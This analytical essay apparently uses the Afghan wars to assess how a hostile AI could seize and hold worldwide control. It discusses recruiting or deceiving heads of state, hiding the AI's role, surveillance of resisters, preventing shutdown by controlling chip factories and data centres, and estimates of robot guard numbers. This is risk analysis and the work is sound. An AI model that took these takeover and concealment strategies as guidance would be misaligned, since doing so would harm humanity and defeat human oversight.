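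This dependence protects humanity only if workers would refuse to help. Many would not know they were working for a hostile AI, and others would need the wages. Afghan trucking companies supplied American bases while paying off armed groups along the road. Power station workers also have a reason to keep the station running whoever is in charge, because their own families need the electricity. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical work.

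The need for workers is therefore a stronger obstacle to killing everyone than to ruling them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues against Vermeer that an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry and could wait for better robots. Waiting would be riskier for an AI that did not yet have control, because people might discover its plans or a rival might overtake it.

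### Refuge and outside help

The Taliban's leaders survived in Pakistan because the United States was not willing to invade it. If an AI controlled every country, its opponents would have no foreign country to shelter or supply them. Refuge and outside supply would matter mainly during a takeover, or after one that succeeded in only part of the world.

Nuclear weapons are one reason to expect some states to hold out. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview on the subject, notes that command bunkers 700 metres underground are immune to strikes however well AI aims them. A first strike that was 95 percent effective would still be a huge gamble, because a target with 200 warheads would have ten left. But the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are open to cyberattack, and deterrence works by threatening something the attacker values. An AI might not mind losing cities, and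 although it would probably mind losing data centres, a government could threaten those only if it knew which ones the AI was using.

Other AIs might help people, as the United States helped the mujahideen. Karnofsky is pessimistic about this, arguing that having many AIs in different hands would not protect humanity if they shared an interest in overthrowing it and worked together. The reader who raised Afghanistan with Kokotajlo instead imagined several AIs that each have a chance to seize power at different times but don't take it because none is sure of winning. Nobody can yet say which is more likely. Even a friendly AI would presumably have its own aims and might stop helping when it no longer suited them, as the Americans stopped arming the mujahideen.

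An AI could also be the insurgent. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes how loosely coordinated AIs might fight a guerrilla war inside a human state. Goldstein thinks a state with weak institutions would be most at risk. A government might even shelter a dangerous AI because it was useful against a rival, as Pakistan sheltered the Taliban partly out of fear of India. The Afghan wars would then be a reason for more worry, because they show how hard it is to destroy an opponent that a state protects.

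### Will

Each modern invader of Afghanistan could leave and carry on much as before. An AI adversary would have no voters to answer to and no distant home to go back to. If it expected people to shut it down after a failed attempt, it would have at least as much at stake as the people resisting it. Waiting for it to lose interest, as the Taliban waited for the Americans, would be unlikely to work.

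A hostile AI might care little about holding land. Guarding a region would take robots and electricity that it could use elsewhere, so it might abandon places that caused trouble. Britain gave up Kandahar in 1881 for similar reasons but kept control of Afghan foreign policy. An AI could likewise withdraw from a region without giving up power over the people in it.

Goldstein argues that both sides in a war have a reason to make a deal, because fighting destroys things they could have shared. But he expects deals between people and AI to be hard to reach and keep. Each side could easily misjudge the other's strength, and an AI that was quickly growing stronger could not credibly promise to respect the terms later. The Spanish, for example, broke their treaties with the peoples who had helped them defeat the Aztecs. Goldstein also points out that human enemies sometimes agree to spare civilians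 or cities because both sides have them, while an AI may have neither. His analysis covers AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. He thinks a far more powerful AI would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

### Knowing who resists

American forces often could not tell who their enemies were, but an AI adversary might know much more. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical AI that routinely breaks into phones and other devices, which gives it constant insight into what people are planning. It could also read far more messages than any team of human analysts.

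People could respond as the Taliban did, by swapping SIM cards or switching off phone masts. But resistance groups that relied on couriers would be slower and smaller, and in a rich city a person without a phone might attract attention. The Taliban also had neighbours who already knew and sheltered them, which many city dwellers lack.

Even very good surveillance does not reveal everyone's intentions. The Americans watched Zemari Ahmadi by drone for eight hours and still mistook him for a bomber. An AI might make fewer such mistakes, but it might also have less reason to avoid them. Killing the wrong people hurt the Americans because they needed Afghans to support a government. If an AI did not need anyone's support, new enemies would matter to it only if they could damage its machines.

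### Local clients

Every modern invader of Afghanistan needed Afghans to govern for it, and an AI with few robots would need human allies at least as badly. Karnofsky suggests that it could recruit them with money, lies, threats or a genuine promise of better treatment after it won. In his essay on the conquistadors, Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers of the winning side.

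The quickest way to gain control of a large organisation may be to win over the person who runs it. A president or party leader commands an army, a police force and a bureaucracy, and most of their members will follow orders that look legal. After 1945 the Americans governed Japan through its emperor and existing officials, with far less trouble than they had in Iraq after dismantling much of the state in 2003. An AI that persuaded or deceived a head of state could likewise start with a government already in place.

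A hostile AI could also hide its role, which the British could not do. Everyone in Kabul could see that foreign soldiers had put Shah Shuja on the throne. Voters might never learn that a president was acting on an AI's advice, or they might know and not object, since by then many of them would be taking advice from AI themselves.

Clients have their own plans, as the British found with Abdur Rahman and the Americans with Sherzai. An AI could watch its clients more closely than Macnaghten or the Americans did and would be harder to fool. It would still depend on people who could change their minds, and it would find it hard to keep a secret that thousands of people were acting on. Vermeer lists the ability to win human help and stay hidden as one of four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. The others are the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, and the ability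 to keep operating without people.

Clients become less important as machines take over their work. Cotra worries especially about the point at which AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, because it could then manage with a small group of volunteers or people it had coerced.

### Guarding 8.2 billion people

A conventional occupation of the world's 8.2 billion people would require 164 million security personnel under the planners' rule of 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants.

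Karnofsky estimated an even higher number of AIs, calculating that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. But copies in a data centre cannot search houses, and if production of humanoid robots doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, manufacturers would not have made 164 million until 2037.

The 164 million figure is only a rough guide, because the rule behind it is weak even for human armies. It also includes local soldiers and police. The world already has perhaps 40 million of them, and an AI that controlled most governments would inherit many, though some would desert. A robot that could stay on duty all day might replace three people on eight-hour shifts, which would cut the number needed to about 55 million, and good surveillance might cut it further.

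The rule also assumes that the occupier wants to protect and control the whole population. An AI might care only about the people whose work it needed. If it needed 50 million workers, 20 guards per 1,000 would be one million guards, and it would need fewer as robots replaced the workers. It might guard other people only near its own equipment.

The true number could also be higher than 164 million. The Soviets and their client roughly met the standard in 1988 but still did not control most villages. People defending the whole world from an AI might fight harder than Afghans who could choose to live quietly under Kabul's rule.

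### What Afghans never had to do

Afghans defeated the great powers mainly by outlasting them. Afghan fighters never seriously threatened London, Moscow or Washington, and they did not need to. Al-Qaeda did attack the United States from Afghanistan, but that attack brought the American army in. Humanity could not win by outlasting an AI that had nowhere else to go, and would probably have to destroy or retake control of the AI's equipment.

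Afghans also suffered terrible losses in outlasting an invader. The reported 1.3 million Afghan deaths in the Soviet war amount to about 8 percent of the pre-war population, equivalent to about 650 million people worldwide today. Even a death toll of 400,000 would scale up to about 200 million. Millions of Afghans could at least flee to other countries, which nobody could do after a worldwide takeover.

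An AI adversary may also want less than the invaders of Afghanistan did. It could try to disempower people without governing how they live. The Americans got into trouble mainly when they tried to build a government that villagers would obey, and an AI could skip that step. It would still have to keep people from shutting it down or building a rival, which would mean controlling the main chip factories and data centres. There are far fewer of these than there are villages in Afghanistan, so the task might look more like Afonso's seizure of ports. It would still be a large task, because the AI would also have to monitor the many chips already in use elsewhere indefinitely.

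The analogy with Afghanistan is closest for an AI that still needs tens of millions of human workers. Like the invaders, it would have to get obedience from people who could strike, steal or sabotage. Once robots could do that work, the AI would need little from people, and the difficulty of governing Afghan villages would be much weaker evidence about its chances.

The Afghan wars also cannot show how much greater intelligence would help, because the invaders were richer than the Afghans but no more intelligent. *AI can win a conflict against us* compares a conflict between AI and humans to one between humans and chimpanzees, which humans would win even with equal numbers, despite being physically weaker. Zweibelson (2023) observes in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* that humans made the decisions in every war until very recently, so military history offers little guide to a non-human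 opponent.

Being smarter would not have solved all of the invaders' problems. The Politburo foresaw many of the dangers and invaded anyway. But an intelligent adversary could learn from these wars that occupying hostile villages is a bad way to gain power, and look for a way to avoid occupying them.
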